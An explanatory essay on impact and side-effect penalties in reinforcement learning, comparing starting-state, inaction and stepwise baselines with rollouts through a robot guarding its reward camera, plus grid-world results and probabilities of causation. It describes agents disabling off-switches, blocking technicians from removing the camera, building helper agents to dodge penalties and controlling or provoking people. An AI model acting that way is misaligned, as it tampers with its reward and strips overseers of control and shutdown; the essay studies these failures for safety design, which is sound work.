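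The charge also depends on when we read the cameras. Suppose the robot leaves the shelf alone and smashes the camera at step 2. Measured against inaction, the charge is 10 if an engineer reads both cameras after step 2, but 0 if she waits until after step 6. We read at the end of step 6 throughout, but an investigator who could pick the time after seeing the data could decide whether the robot is charged.

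### Interference

So far we have used the charge to judge the robot afterwards. If we subtract it from the robot's reward during training, the robot will learn to keep the charge low, and some ways of doing this are bad.

With the starting-state baseline, the robot gains by preventing changes that have nothing to do with it. Researchers call this interference. Krakovna and colleagues define it in the 2020 paper by removing the task reward, so that only the side-effects term $r_{\text{aux}}$ remains, and asking whether the agent would still do anything. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

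$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\right]$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. There is an incentive to interfere if some policy has a higher value than the baseline policy, which here means doing nothing.

We can apply the same test to the dust case by scoring the robot only on its final penalty. If the penalty compares the sensor with its starting state, the robot gets 6 for doing nothing and 0 for wiping the lens after every step, so it has a reason to act even with no task. If the penalty instead compares the sensor with a world where the robot never acted, doing nothing gets 0, and no other policy can do better because a penalty can't be negative. The same holds in any environment without randomness, because a robot that does nothing ends up in exactly the world it is compared with. Krakovna and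 colleagues prove a corresponding result for their own method in such environments.

Their two-state example also suggests how easily the incentive arises in a method without a baseline. The agent gets a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. By default the world moves from state 0 to state 1 and can't go back, but the agent can hold it in state 0. Holding it there earns more reward whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$, where $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ are the probabilities that a future task will require each state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent interferes unless a task requiring state 1 is at least a hundred times as likely as one requiring state 0.

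A starting-state penalty can encourage worse behavior than wiping a lens. Suppose a technician comes at step 4 to remove and scrap the camera. The penalty is 10 if the robot lets the technician work and 0 if it blocks the door. An agent may have a reason to block the door even without a penalty. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes simulated agents with an incentive to protect their reward function, including by blocking outside processes that would corrupt it. A starting-state penalty would give the robot another reason to guard its camera against the people responsible for it.

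### Clinginess

Alexander Turner calls a related failure "clinginess", in which an agent avoids having certain effects itself and also stops people from having them. He found the problem in his own proposal, whitelisting, which penalizes any change to an object unless the change is on an approved list. If the penalty applies no matter who made the change, the agent has a reason to prevent everyone's changes. Turner attributes this partly to the agent treating people as objects in its surroundings rather than as agents who make choices.

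One commenter on *Worrying about the vase whitelisting* considered this the most damning of the proposal's known failures. The commenter argued that adding a safeguard to an AI with good goals shouldn't spoil those goals, but that this one would make the AI try to reduce the impact of everything in the universe.

The inaction baseline fixes the simplest version, because it already includes whatever people would have done anyway. It doesn't fix the version in which people react to the agent. In Turner's example, the agent pushes a vase to one side, and a person who can now reach it decides to break it. The vase would have survived if the agent had done nothing, so the agent gets the penalty. Similarly, a person might get so tired of our robot's motor noise that they smash the camera. The penalty relative to the inaction baseline is 10, and a robot trained with such penalties has a reason to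 keep people away from the camera.

We could treat people's choices as their own responsibility and leave them out of the penalty, but then the robot could avoid the penalty by provoking or persuading somebody to destroy the camera. Turner thought this trade-off might be fundamental, because an agent penalized for other people's reactions has a reason to control those people, while an agent that isn't has a reason to use them. A broad enough penalty might discourage controlling people, since that is itself a large effect, but ours depends only on the camera.

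### Offsetting

The inaction baseline creates a different bad incentive, called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own good work. Turner and colleagues imagine a robot that gets a reward for rescuing things people have thrown away by mistake. It rescues a vase, collects the reward, and then disposes of the vase anyway. The vase would be gone if the robot had never acted, so the penalty continues for as long as the vase stays intact.

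The prop case is similar, but whether the penalty encourages the robot to pull the prop away depends on how we treat gains. Our penalty ignores them. If the robot leaves the prop in place, the camera ends at 10 against a baseline of 0, and the penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero if the robot pulls the prop away, so it gives the robot no reason to either destroy the camera or preserve it. If we penalized the absolute difference instead, the penalty would be |0 − 10| = 10 for leaving the prop in place and zero for pulling it away, which would encourage the robot to destroy the camera.

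Some offsetting is welcome. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. We want the agent to undo its own action by closing the door. This differs from the earlier example because opening the door was only a means to the task, whereas saving the vase was the task. Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode, which gives the agent a reason to close the door, and using the task reward to prevent unwanted offsetting. A designer could, for instance, reward the agent in every state where the rescued vase is intact instead of once for the rescue.

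Lindner and colleagues raised three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore harm that comes with the finished task. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing the task has a reason to avoid being shut down. They concluded that offsetting was still unsolved.

The remedy has a more basic problem with reward sensors, because it relies on the task reward, which comes from the camera. A robot that breaks the camera may also disrupt the rewards that were supposed to discourage it from doing so.

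Vika suggests another repair, restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. This works in the prop case if the robot gets a single reward at step 2 for saving the camera. The imagined robot stands idle from then on, the prop stays where it is, the baseline at step 6 is 10, and the penalty for the destroyed camera is 10. But the proposal assumes rewards are rare. If the camera gives a reward at every step, the baseline would restart at every step, and we would again be comparing one action at a time.

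Naiff and Goel think the age of the effect also matters. A short-lived incentive to undo things may be useful or at least fairly harmless, but reversing a change from long ago could do serious damage because people will have made decisions that depend on it.

### What happened in the grid worlds

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested whether agents would behave in these ways. They used tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action in each state and corrects the entries as it goes. The agents acted at random at first, explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, and then followed what they had learned for another 1,000. The results are averages over 20 random seeds.

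Each penalty combined a baseline with a measure of deviation. Unreachability measures how hard it is to get from the current state back to the baseline state. Relative reachability is the average loss of access to all states. The loss for each state is its reachability from the baseline minus its reachability from the agent's current state, or zero if the difference is negative. In a room with two vases there are four states, all reachable while both vases are intact. After the agent breaks one vase, it can reach only two of them, so the penalty is 2/4 = ½. The third measure, attainable utility, replaces access to states with the reward that the agent could earn under various other reward functions.

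The researchers also varied whether they used discounting and whether a measure counted only decreases, as relative reachability does above, or all differences. With discounting, a state counts as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there, so even reversible changes can incur a penalty.

They scored the agents on a performance function that the agents couldn't see, scaled so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour. They tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for every penalty in every environment, and kept the one with the highest average performance over the last 100 episodes. This favours the penalties, since a real designer has no such score to tune against. The failures are therefore more convincing than the successes, because when a penalty scored 0 in an environment, none of the eight weights did better.

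In the sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square. Knocking the sushi off the belt doesn't change the number of steps the agent needs. Without any penalty, agents scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0, because the agents took the sushi off the belt to stop the person eating it. All the penalties with the inaction baseline scored close to 1. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline also avoided interference, but only because the belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does. The penalty therefore stayed at its maximum, and the agent couldn't reduce it by interfering.

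In the vase environment, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. An episode lasts 20 steps, long enough to put the vase back. Agents without a penalty scored 0.98, and every penalty with the starting-state baseline did well. With the inaction baseline, discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability scored 0 because the agents took the vase off, collected the reward and returned it to the belt. This behavior is called offsetting. The undiscounted versions that counted only decreases avoided it, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty. Every version that counted all differences led to offsetting. Discounted attainable utility that counted only decreases avoided it some of the time, which the researchers attributed to convergence problems.

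The box environment tests the measure more than the baseline. A box blocks the way to a goal with a reward of 50, each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and the shortest route pushes the box irreversibly into a corner. Nothing moves unless the agent acts, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are identical. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, because pushing the box in either direction makes the original state unreachable and incurs the maximum penalty. The other two measures scored close to 1.

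| Environment | Measure | Starting state | Inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Takes the sushi | Leaves it alone |
| Vase | Relative reachability, discounted | Keeps the vase safe | Puts it back on the belt |
| Vase | Relative reachability, undiscounted, decreases only | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the vase safe |
| Box | Unreachability | Pushes it into the corner | Pushes it into the corner |
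| Box | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Moves it safely | Moves it safely |

### Later tests

Turner and colleagues ran a separate comparison in five grid worlds, using attainable utility with 30 randomly generated reward functions. Most of their agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. With the starting-state baseline, the agent went out of its way to stop a pallet moving towards a person, another case of interference. With the inaction baseline, it rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt. Because the code and most details of the measures were different, this is reasonably good evidence that the baselines cause the behaviour. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reprints these results, so it isn't another replication.

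In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested the sushi belt again with an agent rewarded for keeping future tasks achievable. Over 10 seeds, the agent interfered once per episode on average without a baseline and never with an inaction baseline. When a small neural network estimated the reward instead, the averages over 50 seeds were 0.64 without the baseline and 0.05 with it. The baseline didn't change the number of side effects in the other environments, as we would expect if it only filters out changes that the agent didn't cause.

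These worlds are all tiny, and none contains a reward sensor that the agent can damage. Later work has tended to build on the designs without rerunning the comparison. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from attainable utility and measures each action against a designated baseline action.

### The off-switch, and a camera that gets better

We haven't yet said how our penalty should treat an agent that leaves the sensor in better condition than the baseline. Another experiment in the 2018 paper bears on this question. The agent could disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties led the agent to disable the switch when they counted only decreases, and to leave it alone when they counted all differences, including gains.

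The reason is that an idle agent gets shut down, while an agent that has disabled the switch can reach more states and earn more reward. A penalty on decreases therefore has nothing to penalize, but a penalty on all differences counts the extra ability as a large departure from the baseline. The finding depends partly on how the environment represents interruption. Krakovna and colleagues note that it doesn't hold in another grid world where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

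Turner's group also found that counting only decreases led the agent to disable the switch. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, which summarizes both sets of experiments, reports that the two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline. In the 2018 paper, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty that used this baseline, probably because disabling the switch was irreversible. In Turner's version, the agent disabled it unless the penalty weight was above 1, a setting at which agents in these experiments never finished an episode by reaching the goal. The evidence against counting only decreases is therefore stronger for the inaction baseline than for the starting-state baseline.

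Our charge counts only decreases, so it has the same gap. Suppose again that a technician is going to scrap the camera at step 4. In the inaction world, the camera ends at 0. If the robot locks the technician out, the real camera ends at 10 and the charge is max(0 − 10, 0) = 0. This is correct in that the robot did no damage, but a zero charge doesn't rule out reward tampering, because the robot has still taken control of its reward sensor away from the people who run it.

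Counting all differences would catch this robot, but it would also penalize honest maintenance. In the dust case, a robot that keeps the lens clean ends with a camera at 10 against an inaction baseline of 4, so the penalty would be 6, the same as for 6 points of damage. Krakovna and colleagues warn more generally that penalizing all differences can get in the way of changes we want.

Lindner and colleagues argue that neither the size of a change nor a rule about its direction can settle this. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The penalty gives it a reason to choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste, and adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't help. A camera's condition score has a similar problem. Turning up the sensitivity might be a repair if the image was too dark, or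 tampering if it makes the robot's work look better than it is, and the score could rise by the same amount in both cases. To tell them apart, the investigator needs to know which changes the operator wanted.

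## Comparing one action at a time

The stepwise inaction baseline can penalize the robot for pulling the prop away. Turner and colleagues introduced it to compare each action with doing nothing at that time step. The imagined world branches off from the real one for a single step, and the next comparison starts from the real world.

### One imagined step

With $T_\varnothing$ again standing for one step in which the robot takes the no-op, the baseline state and the charge are

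$$s'_t = T_\varnothing(s_{t-1}), \qquad \text{charge} = \sum_{t=1}^{6} \max\big(c(T_\varnothing(s_{t-1})) - c(s_t),\ 0\big)$$

An engineer takes the recorded state of the world before a step, predicts the camera's condition after one no-op, and subtracts its actual condition after that step. She does this for all six steps and adds up the results. Each prediction covers only one step, so errors have less time to grow than in a six-step simulation. But she needs a record of everything near the camera at every step, whereas the inaction baseline needs only the record from the start.

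Dust takes one point off the lens in each step whether or not the robot moves, so every comparison and the total are zero. In the prop case, steps 1 to 4 also give zero. At step 5, the imagined robot leaves the prop alone and its camera stays at 10, while the real camera drops to 0, so the penalty is 10. The rescue at step 2 does not offset the later damage.

Comparing one action at a time also helps with the robot that wiped the lens after every step and hit it once. The inaction baseline gave zero for this robot. If each wipe counts as part of its step, the stepwise charge is 2, because the blow took off 3 points and the wipe in the same step saved 1.

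Turner and colleagues wanted to penalize an agent once for an action, instead of at every later step in which the effect persists, and to give no penalty for doing nothing. Penalizing the action only once removes the reason for offsetting, because after the agent has rescued the vase, the next imagined step starts with a rescued vase and there is no deviation left to cancel. In the grid worlds of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent avoided both interference on the sushi belt and offsetting with the vase under every penalty that used this baseline.

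The baseline also treats other people's reactions differently. Turner and colleagues interpret it as assuming that the processes around the agent keep responding to its actions, and they meant it to allow for human responses. If the robot's motor noise drives a person to smash the camera, going quiet for the single step in which they swing would not stop them. The penalty is therefore zero, so the robot has no reason to keep people away, but it also has no reason to avoid provoking them.

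In July 2020, Vika wrote that the stepwise baseline was then considered the best. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still chose it, for the same reasons Turner's group gave.

### A box on a belt

This comparison does not detect delayed damage. Suppose a conveyor belt runs towards the camera. The robot puts a heavy box on the belt at step 2 and then stands still. At step 5 the box hits the camera, whose condition falls from 10 to 2.

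| Step | What the robot does | Actual condition afterwards | If it was idle in this step only | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stands still | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | Puts the box on the belt | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | Stands still | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | Stands still | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | Stands still | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | Stands still | 2 | 2 | 0 |

At the end of step 2, the camera is intact with or without the box on the belt. At step 5, the imagined step begins with the box already on its way, so idling wouldn't protect the camera. The total is 0, while the starting-state and inaction baselines both give 8. Vika's example is an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise. By the time the vase reaches the ground, a broken vase is the default outcome.

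Measuring deviation by its future effects helps only partly. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is shut down unless it disables a switch within the first two time steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent is on. Disabling the switch at step 1 gives a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 with the $\gamma$ of 0.996 in their experiments. Waiting one step reduces that total by only 1, because an agent pursuing the auxiliary reward could still disable the switch at step 2. The penalty for disabling it is therefore 1, even though an agent that kept doing nothing would be shut down. Their learning agent, which had no model of the environment, failed the off-switch test for this reason.

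### Inaction rollouts

The usual remedy is to use inaction rollouts, which predict what would follow from a given state if the agent did nothing from then on. The engineer makes one rollout from the actual state after step $t$ and another from the stepwise baseline state, then compares the camera's state in the two rollouts at the end of step 6.

Let $F_t$ be the condition the camera would have at the end of step 6 if the robot did nothing after step $t$. The charge for step $t$ is then

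$$\max(F_{t-1} - F_t,\ 0)$$

$F_{t-1}$ describes the baseline, because a robot that idles in step $t$ and keeps idling has done nothing since step $t-1$.

In the belt case, $F_0$ and $F_1$ are 10 and all later values are 2. The charge is 10 − 2 = 8, and it applies to step 2, when the robot put the box on the belt. In the prop case, the values from $F_0$ to $F_6$ are 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, so the charge for the pull at step 5 is still 10. In the dust case, every value is 4, so the charge is still 0.

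However, rollouts bring back part of the problem with other people's reactions. If the engineer can predict that the motor noise will drive somebody to smash the camera, the robot receives a penalty of 10 for whichever action made this certain.

The result also depends on how far ahead the engineer looks. Turner and colleagues compare their rollouts at one fixed time, step 9 in their planning experiments. This is simple but misses anything that happens later. If our engineer looked only two steps ahead, she would miss the box. Her rollouts from step 2 would stop at step 4, before the collision, and from step 3 onwards the box is on the belt in both worlds. Reading at the end of step 6 would likewise miss a box that arrives at step 8.

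Krakovna and colleagues avoid a cut-off by averaging over all future times, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma$ at each step. If $V(s)$ is the value of a state, which for us is the camera's condition, the rollout value is

$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V\big(T_\varnothing^{\,k}(s)\big)$$

Splitting off the first term gives a recursive formula, which saves working out the infinite sum:

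$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\,V(s) + \gamma\, RV\big(T_\varnothing(s)\big)$$

The paper prints the recursion with an extra factor of $1-\gamma$ on the last term, which makes it inconsistent with the paper's sum. The recursion also assumes that chance plays no part, so the 2018 paper has no stepwise results for the off-switch.

We can apply the formula to the belt by working backwards. After the collision the condition stays at 2, so the rollout value is 2. One step earlier it is $(1-\gamma)\cdot 10 + \gamma\cdot 2 = 10 - 8\gamma$. Two steps before that, just after the robot has put the box on the belt, it is $10 - 8\gamma^3$. Without the box it would be 10, so the penalty at step 2 is $8\gamma^3$, or about 7.8 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. The penalty shrinks as the harm takes longer to arrive, so with a slow enough belt the robot would receive only a small penalty for the damage.

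### Paying for damage that never happens

Now suppose the robot takes the box back off the belt at step 4. The box never reaches the camera, so the camera's condition stays at 10. But $F_2$ was 2, so the penalty of 8 from step 2 remains. Removing the box raises the predicted condition from 2 back to 10, but the formula does not count increases.

The reason lies in how the six steps add up. Without the cut-off at zero, the intermediate values would cancel:

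$$\sum_{t=1}^{6} (F_{t-1} - F_t) = F_0 - F_6$$

$F_0$ is the camera's final condition if the robot never acts, and $F_6$ is its actual final condition, so the result is the difference that the inaction baseline measures. With the cut-off, the total includes every loss but no gains. The rollout charge therefore can't be lower than the inaction charge, and it is higher whenever some of the robot's actions harm the camera and others help it.

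This is what we want with the prop, because an earlier rescue shouldn't offset later destruction. But with the box, we would rather the removal cancelled the danger. The formula can't distinguish the two cases, because it adds up the losses whether the gain came before or after them.

A penalty of 8 for the removed box is defensible as a penalty for putting the camera at risk, but not as one for damage. It is also a poor training signal, because a robot that has already received the penalty can't reduce it by removing the box. If we penalized gains as well as losses, removing the box would add another penalty of 8, while leaving it would add none.

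Rollouts also make the choice of no-op more important, because they repeat it. In the load case, suppose the no-op is to turn the motors off. Lifting the load at step 2 then lowers the predicted condition from 10 to 0, because the load would fall if the motors stopped. The lift therefore gets a penalty of 10, while the deliberate smash at step 4 gets none because the predicted condition is already 0.

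A robot that lifted the load, never touched the camera and lowered the load safely to the floor would get the same total penalty of 10, even though that total looks right for the robot that smashed the camera. If the no-op is holding position, lifting the load adds no penalty and smashing the camera adds 10.

A robot can even be penalized several times for the same hypothetical accident. Suppose it lifts the load over the camera at steps 1, 3 and 5 and puts it down safely at steps 2, 4 and 6. With motors off as the no-op, the total penalty is 30, although the camera stays at 10.

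Lindner and colleagues object to having the agent do nothing in the rollout. An agent that jumps, for example, can't prepare for its landing if it isn't allowed to act after take-off. They suggest developing other rollout policies, such as the agent's current policy. Using the current policy gives the right answer if our robot plans to take the box off the belt, because the predicted camera ends at 10 and step 2 gets no penalty.

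But if we compare the robot's own plan with an idle baseline, a robot that hits the camera at step 3 gets a penalty of 8 at each of the first three steps, even though it stands still for the first two. We could let the baseline robot follow the plan too, after its one idle step. This removes the penalties for standing still, but the penalty for the hit then depends on whether a robot that stood idle at step 3 would hit the camera at step 4 instead.

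### The door and the red light

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) recommend against the stepwise baseline because it does not reward repairs. Their example is again the agent that can leave the front door open, which lets the wind break a vase.

When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase and the agent receives a penalty for it. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent later closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the baseline includes the broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no penalty.

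Vika adds a driving example in which the agent is rewarded for reaching point B at the end of a straight road. It has to accelerate to get there, and after that a no-op keeps the car moving at a constant speed. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The rollout predicts the collision as soon as the agent accelerates, so the agent is penalized for the collision then, even if it later brakes. At the light, driving on is the default and incurs no penalty, while braking would probably incur one. The inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to stop, because it compares the outcome with a world in which the car never set off.

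Stuart Armstrong, co-author of *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, said the example shows a need for more knowledge of what things mean, since killing a pedestrian is bad but making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Vika replied that the measure of deviation should handle the difference in size between the two effects, and that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it sets up, whether it involves a pedestrian or a pigeon.

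Vika attributes these examples to a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. Under the stepwise baseline, each effect becomes part of the background as soon as the agent has set it in motion, so the agent has no reason to undo either its good work or a danger it has created. Braking at the light is a form of offsetting, because it cancels the earlier acceleration. Like closing the front door, it is desirable, but the baseline contains no information about which effects belong to the task.

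This distinction is usually easier to draw for a reward sensor. Damaging the camera is rarely part of the robot's task, so we nearly always want the robot to take the box off the belt. The difficulty is rewarding this rescue without also letting the robot destroy the camera afterwards.

### Vika's repairs, and some alternatives

Vika's main fixes, described under offsetting, are to reward every state where the task remains done or, if that isn't feasible, to restart the inaction baseline at each task reward. Restarting the baseline still requires rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. In the belt case, for example, if the robot receives its only reward at step 3, the baseline restarts with the box already on the belt, and the baseline camera also ends at 2. The robot is then never penalized for the collision unless the engineer compares rollouts at the moment of the restart.

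The stepwise baseline also has a practical advantage. An algorithm can compute it from the previous state alone, without knowing the path the agent took or how many steps have passed. This is called the Markov property, and it makes standard reinforcement learning methods easier to apply. Vika suggests two ways of giving the inaction baseline the same property:

- Draw one state at random from the inaction rollout at the start, and use it as the baseline throughout.
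- Compute a single penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with an inaction rollout. In a comment, Vika suggests choosing a random number $N$, running both for $N$ steps and comparing the resulting states.

The random draw would be a bad way to judge our robot. In the dust case, the baseline camera could be in any condition from 10 down to 4, so a robot that never touched the camera could receive a penalty of up to 6. The single penalty avoids that error because it compares both worlds at the same point in time, but it requires a complete model of the environment. An inaction rollout requires only a model of what follows from a no-op.

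Another commenter, adamShimi, asked whether the agent could compare both options with the current state instead, since killing a pedestrian is a bigger change than braking. Turner liked the idea but thought it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is on now and could stay on, so letting itself be shut down would count as a large change.

The results are similarly mixed in the camera cases. If we penalize every drop from one step to the next, the robot gets a penalty of 10 for smashing the camera under the load, and nobody has to choose a no-op. But it again gets a penalty of 6 for dust, and it has a reason to stop a technician from removing the camera.

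Turner also suggested training a "dumber" policy to stand in for inaction at each state. Such a policy could encode what should normally happen, which would help on a winding road, but designers would again have to decide what counts as normal behaviour near a camera.

### Armstrong's objections

In a comment on Vika's post, Armstrong said the red-light example shows that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent. An agent is time-inconsistent if it makes a plan that it will later want to abandon even though it has learned nothing new. This happens in the red-light example if the agent always compares its plans with doing nothing from the current moment on. Before the agent sets off, doing nothing would leave the pedestrian unharmed, so it plans to brake. At the light, doing nothing would lead to the collision, so it no longer has a reason to brake.

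This doesn't apply to every agent that uses the penalty. The penalty for an action depends only on the previous state and the action, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can add up all its future penalties in advance. It would know from the start that running the light will carry no penalty, so it wouldn't plan to brake. That makes its plans consistent but leaves the pedestrian no safer. The stronger objection to the stepwise baseline is therefore Vika's point that it gives the agent no reason to brake.

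Armstrong's other objection, in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, is that an agent can build a second agent with the same goal and then take the no-op at every step. Because the first agent is doing nothing, the actual state always matches the stepwise baseline and the penalty is zero. The second agent can take any action that leaves the first able to keep taking the no-op.

Suppose our robot builds a helper at step 2 and then stands still, and the helper smashes the camera at step 4. The plain stepwise charge is 0. The inaction baseline gives a charge of 10, because a robot that never acted would not have built a helper. Armstrong agrees that a helper doesn't defeat the inaction baseline if the penalty measures facts about the world, as our charge does, rather than the first agent's own abilities.

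Krakovna replied that the problem is one of delayed effects, which the plain stepwise baseline misses with or without a helper. Inaction rollouts are supposed to catch these effects, and they do in our example. Once the helper exists, an idle robot ends up with a broken camera, so building the helper receives a penalty of 10.

The rollouts failed in Armstrong's own example for a different reason. The auxiliary reward was for the first agent pressing a red button itself, and the helper never went near that button. Krakovna suggested choosing auxiliary rewards that a helper is bound to affect, such as a reward for reaching any state except the one before the helper existed.

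In his comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Stuart Armstrong answered that this would require a general way of identifying helpers, which he suspects is impossible. He also argued that some penalty for building a helper isn't enough. The agent incurs it only once, and the helper then works without any penalty, so building one may still carry a smaller penalty than almost any other useful action.

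Krakovna disagreed about identification, because the designer only has to recognize the state before the helper existed. But she accepted that an agent could benefit from building a helper. On a winding road, rollouts can penalize a driver repeatedly for turning the wheel to avoid a crash, and a helper could steer without those penalties. The robot that repeatedly lifts a load has the same incentive. Rollouts freeze only the robot, so a helper could lift each load and put it down safely, which would remove the penalty of 30.

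In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong argues that a clever helper could still get around the rollouts by behaving well in the hypothetical situations that determine the penalty and doing as it liked in the real one, where its maker stays idle. Krakovna doubted that a helper could keep all the relevant values unchanged unless it did nothing itself.

The trick works on penalties that depend on what the robot could achieve if it later started acting. It works less well on a penalty that depends only on the camera's condition. If the robot actually stays idle after building the helper, the inaction rollout describes the real future, so an accurate prediction has to include the smashed camera. The robot could avoid the penalty only if the helper waited until after step 6 to smash the camera.

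### The charges side by side

The load case has two rows in the table because its charges depend on the no-op. With motors off as the no-op, the 10 in the last column is for lifting the load, and the smash adds no charge. In the belt row, the box reaches the camera. If the robot removes the box in time, the rollout charge is still 8 and the other three are 0.

| Case | Starting state | Inaction | Plain stepwise | Stepwise with rollouts |
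|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike: the robot hits the camera | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Dust: the robot never touches the camera | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prop: the robot saves the camera, then destroys it | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Belt: the robot's box hits the camera later | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Load, with motors off as the no-op | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Load, with holding position as the no-op | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

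## Judging sensors and human raters that also change by chance

The camera cases so far involved no chance. Dust settled at a steady rate and the shelf always fell at step 3, so each baseline gave one definite camera condition to compare with the actual one. But real cameras can have loose wires or lose power, and a person who rates an agent's work may be tired one day and generous the next. If the robot had done nothing, there would then be a range of possible outcomes, each with its own probability.

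### How an idle robot can be charged for bad luck

Suppose the camera fails in 10% of episodes even when the robot does nothing, and each failure drops its condition from 10 to 0. Our robot stands still for all six steps. An engineer simulates the inaction baseline once per episode, using fresh random numbers, and subtracts as before. In 9% of episodes the real camera fails and the simulated one doesn't, so the robot gets a penalty of 10. The reverse also happens in 9% of episodes, but our formula turns the negative result into zero. The robot's average penalty is therefore 0.9, even though it does exactly what the baseline does.

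Averaging over thousands of simulated baselines doesn't fix this. The average baseline condition is 9, so the idle robot gets a penalty of 9 whenever its camera fails, which again averages 0.9 per episode.

One solution is to use the same chance events in the real episode and the simulation. If lightning struck during the real episode, it also strikes in the simulation. Another is to compare distributions of outcomes by running many episodes under each policy and measuring how often the camera fails. Neither method would lead us to blame the idle robot for the failure. The first tests whether the robot's actions made a difference in a particular episode, while the second tests whether its policy changes how often the camera fails.

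Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate the difference with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, but the first treatment kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated. You can't tell this from survival rates alone; you also need to know how each treatment works in individual patients.

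A robot could hide damage in the same way. Suppose it repairs every camera that is about to fail and breaks an equal number of working ones. The failure rate stays at 10%, although the robot caused every failure.

### When failures rise from 10% to 25%

Now suppose the camera fails in 10% of episodes under the inaction policy and in 25% under the robot's policy. The excess is 15 percentage points, which is a good measure of how the policy affects cameras in general. But someone investigating one broken camera wants to know how likely it is that this failure would not have happened without the robot's actions. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity:

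$$PN = P(\text{no failure under inaction} \mid \text{the robot acted and the camera failed})$$

Failure rates usually give only a range for it. If $p_1$ is the failure rate with the robot acting and $p_0$ the rate under inaction, then

$$\frac{\max(p_1 - p_0,\ 0)}{p_1} \ \le\ PN\ \le\ \frac{\min(p_1,\ 1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

With our numbers, the lower limit is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 and the upper limit is 0.25/0.25 = 1. The table shows why the rates can't narrow this range. It sorts 1,000 episodes by what would happen to the camera with and without the robot's actions.

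| Outcome for the camera | Robot never prevents a failure | Outcomes with and without the robot are independent | Robot prevents every failure that would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails either way | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Fails only if the robot acts | 150 | 225 | 250 |
| Fails only if the robot is idle | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| Survives either way | 750 | 675 | 650 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |

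Every column has 250 failures with the robot acting and 100 with it idle, so an engineer who knew only the two rates couldn't tell the columns apart.

The probability is exactly 0.6 if the robot never prevents a failure, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. The assumption is plausible for a robot that sometimes bumps into the camera and otherwise ignores it, but not for one that also wipes the lens. If wiping prevents 50 of the 100 background failures, the robot must have caused 200 of the 250 failures that occurred, so the probability is 0.8.

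Even the lower limit of 0.6 holds only if the two rates come from comparable episodes, a condition Tian and Pearl call exogeneity or no confounding. Suppose operators mostly use the robot in dusty rooms, where the camera would fail in 20% of episodes even if the robot stood idle. The lower limit for a failure there is then (0.25 − 0.20)/0.25 = 0.2. Randomly assigning episodes to the robot's policy or to inaction avoids this problem.

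Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubles the risk. This is a cautious reading of "more probable than not", because the probability of necessity must exceed one half whenever the risk more than doubles. Our robot multiplies the risk by 2.5, so it would meet the standard. A robot that raised the failure rate from 10% to 19% wouldn't, although it might have caused every failure that followed its action.

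### If the chance is in the world itself

So far we have assumed that each episode has a definite answer to what would have happened under inaction, even if nobody knows it. But some events may be inherently random, so the same circumstances can lead to different results. Watson and Beckers (2026) prove in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* that the limits stay the same in this case if we make no further assumptions. An investigator can therefore use 0.6 as a minimum without settling whether the world is deterministic.

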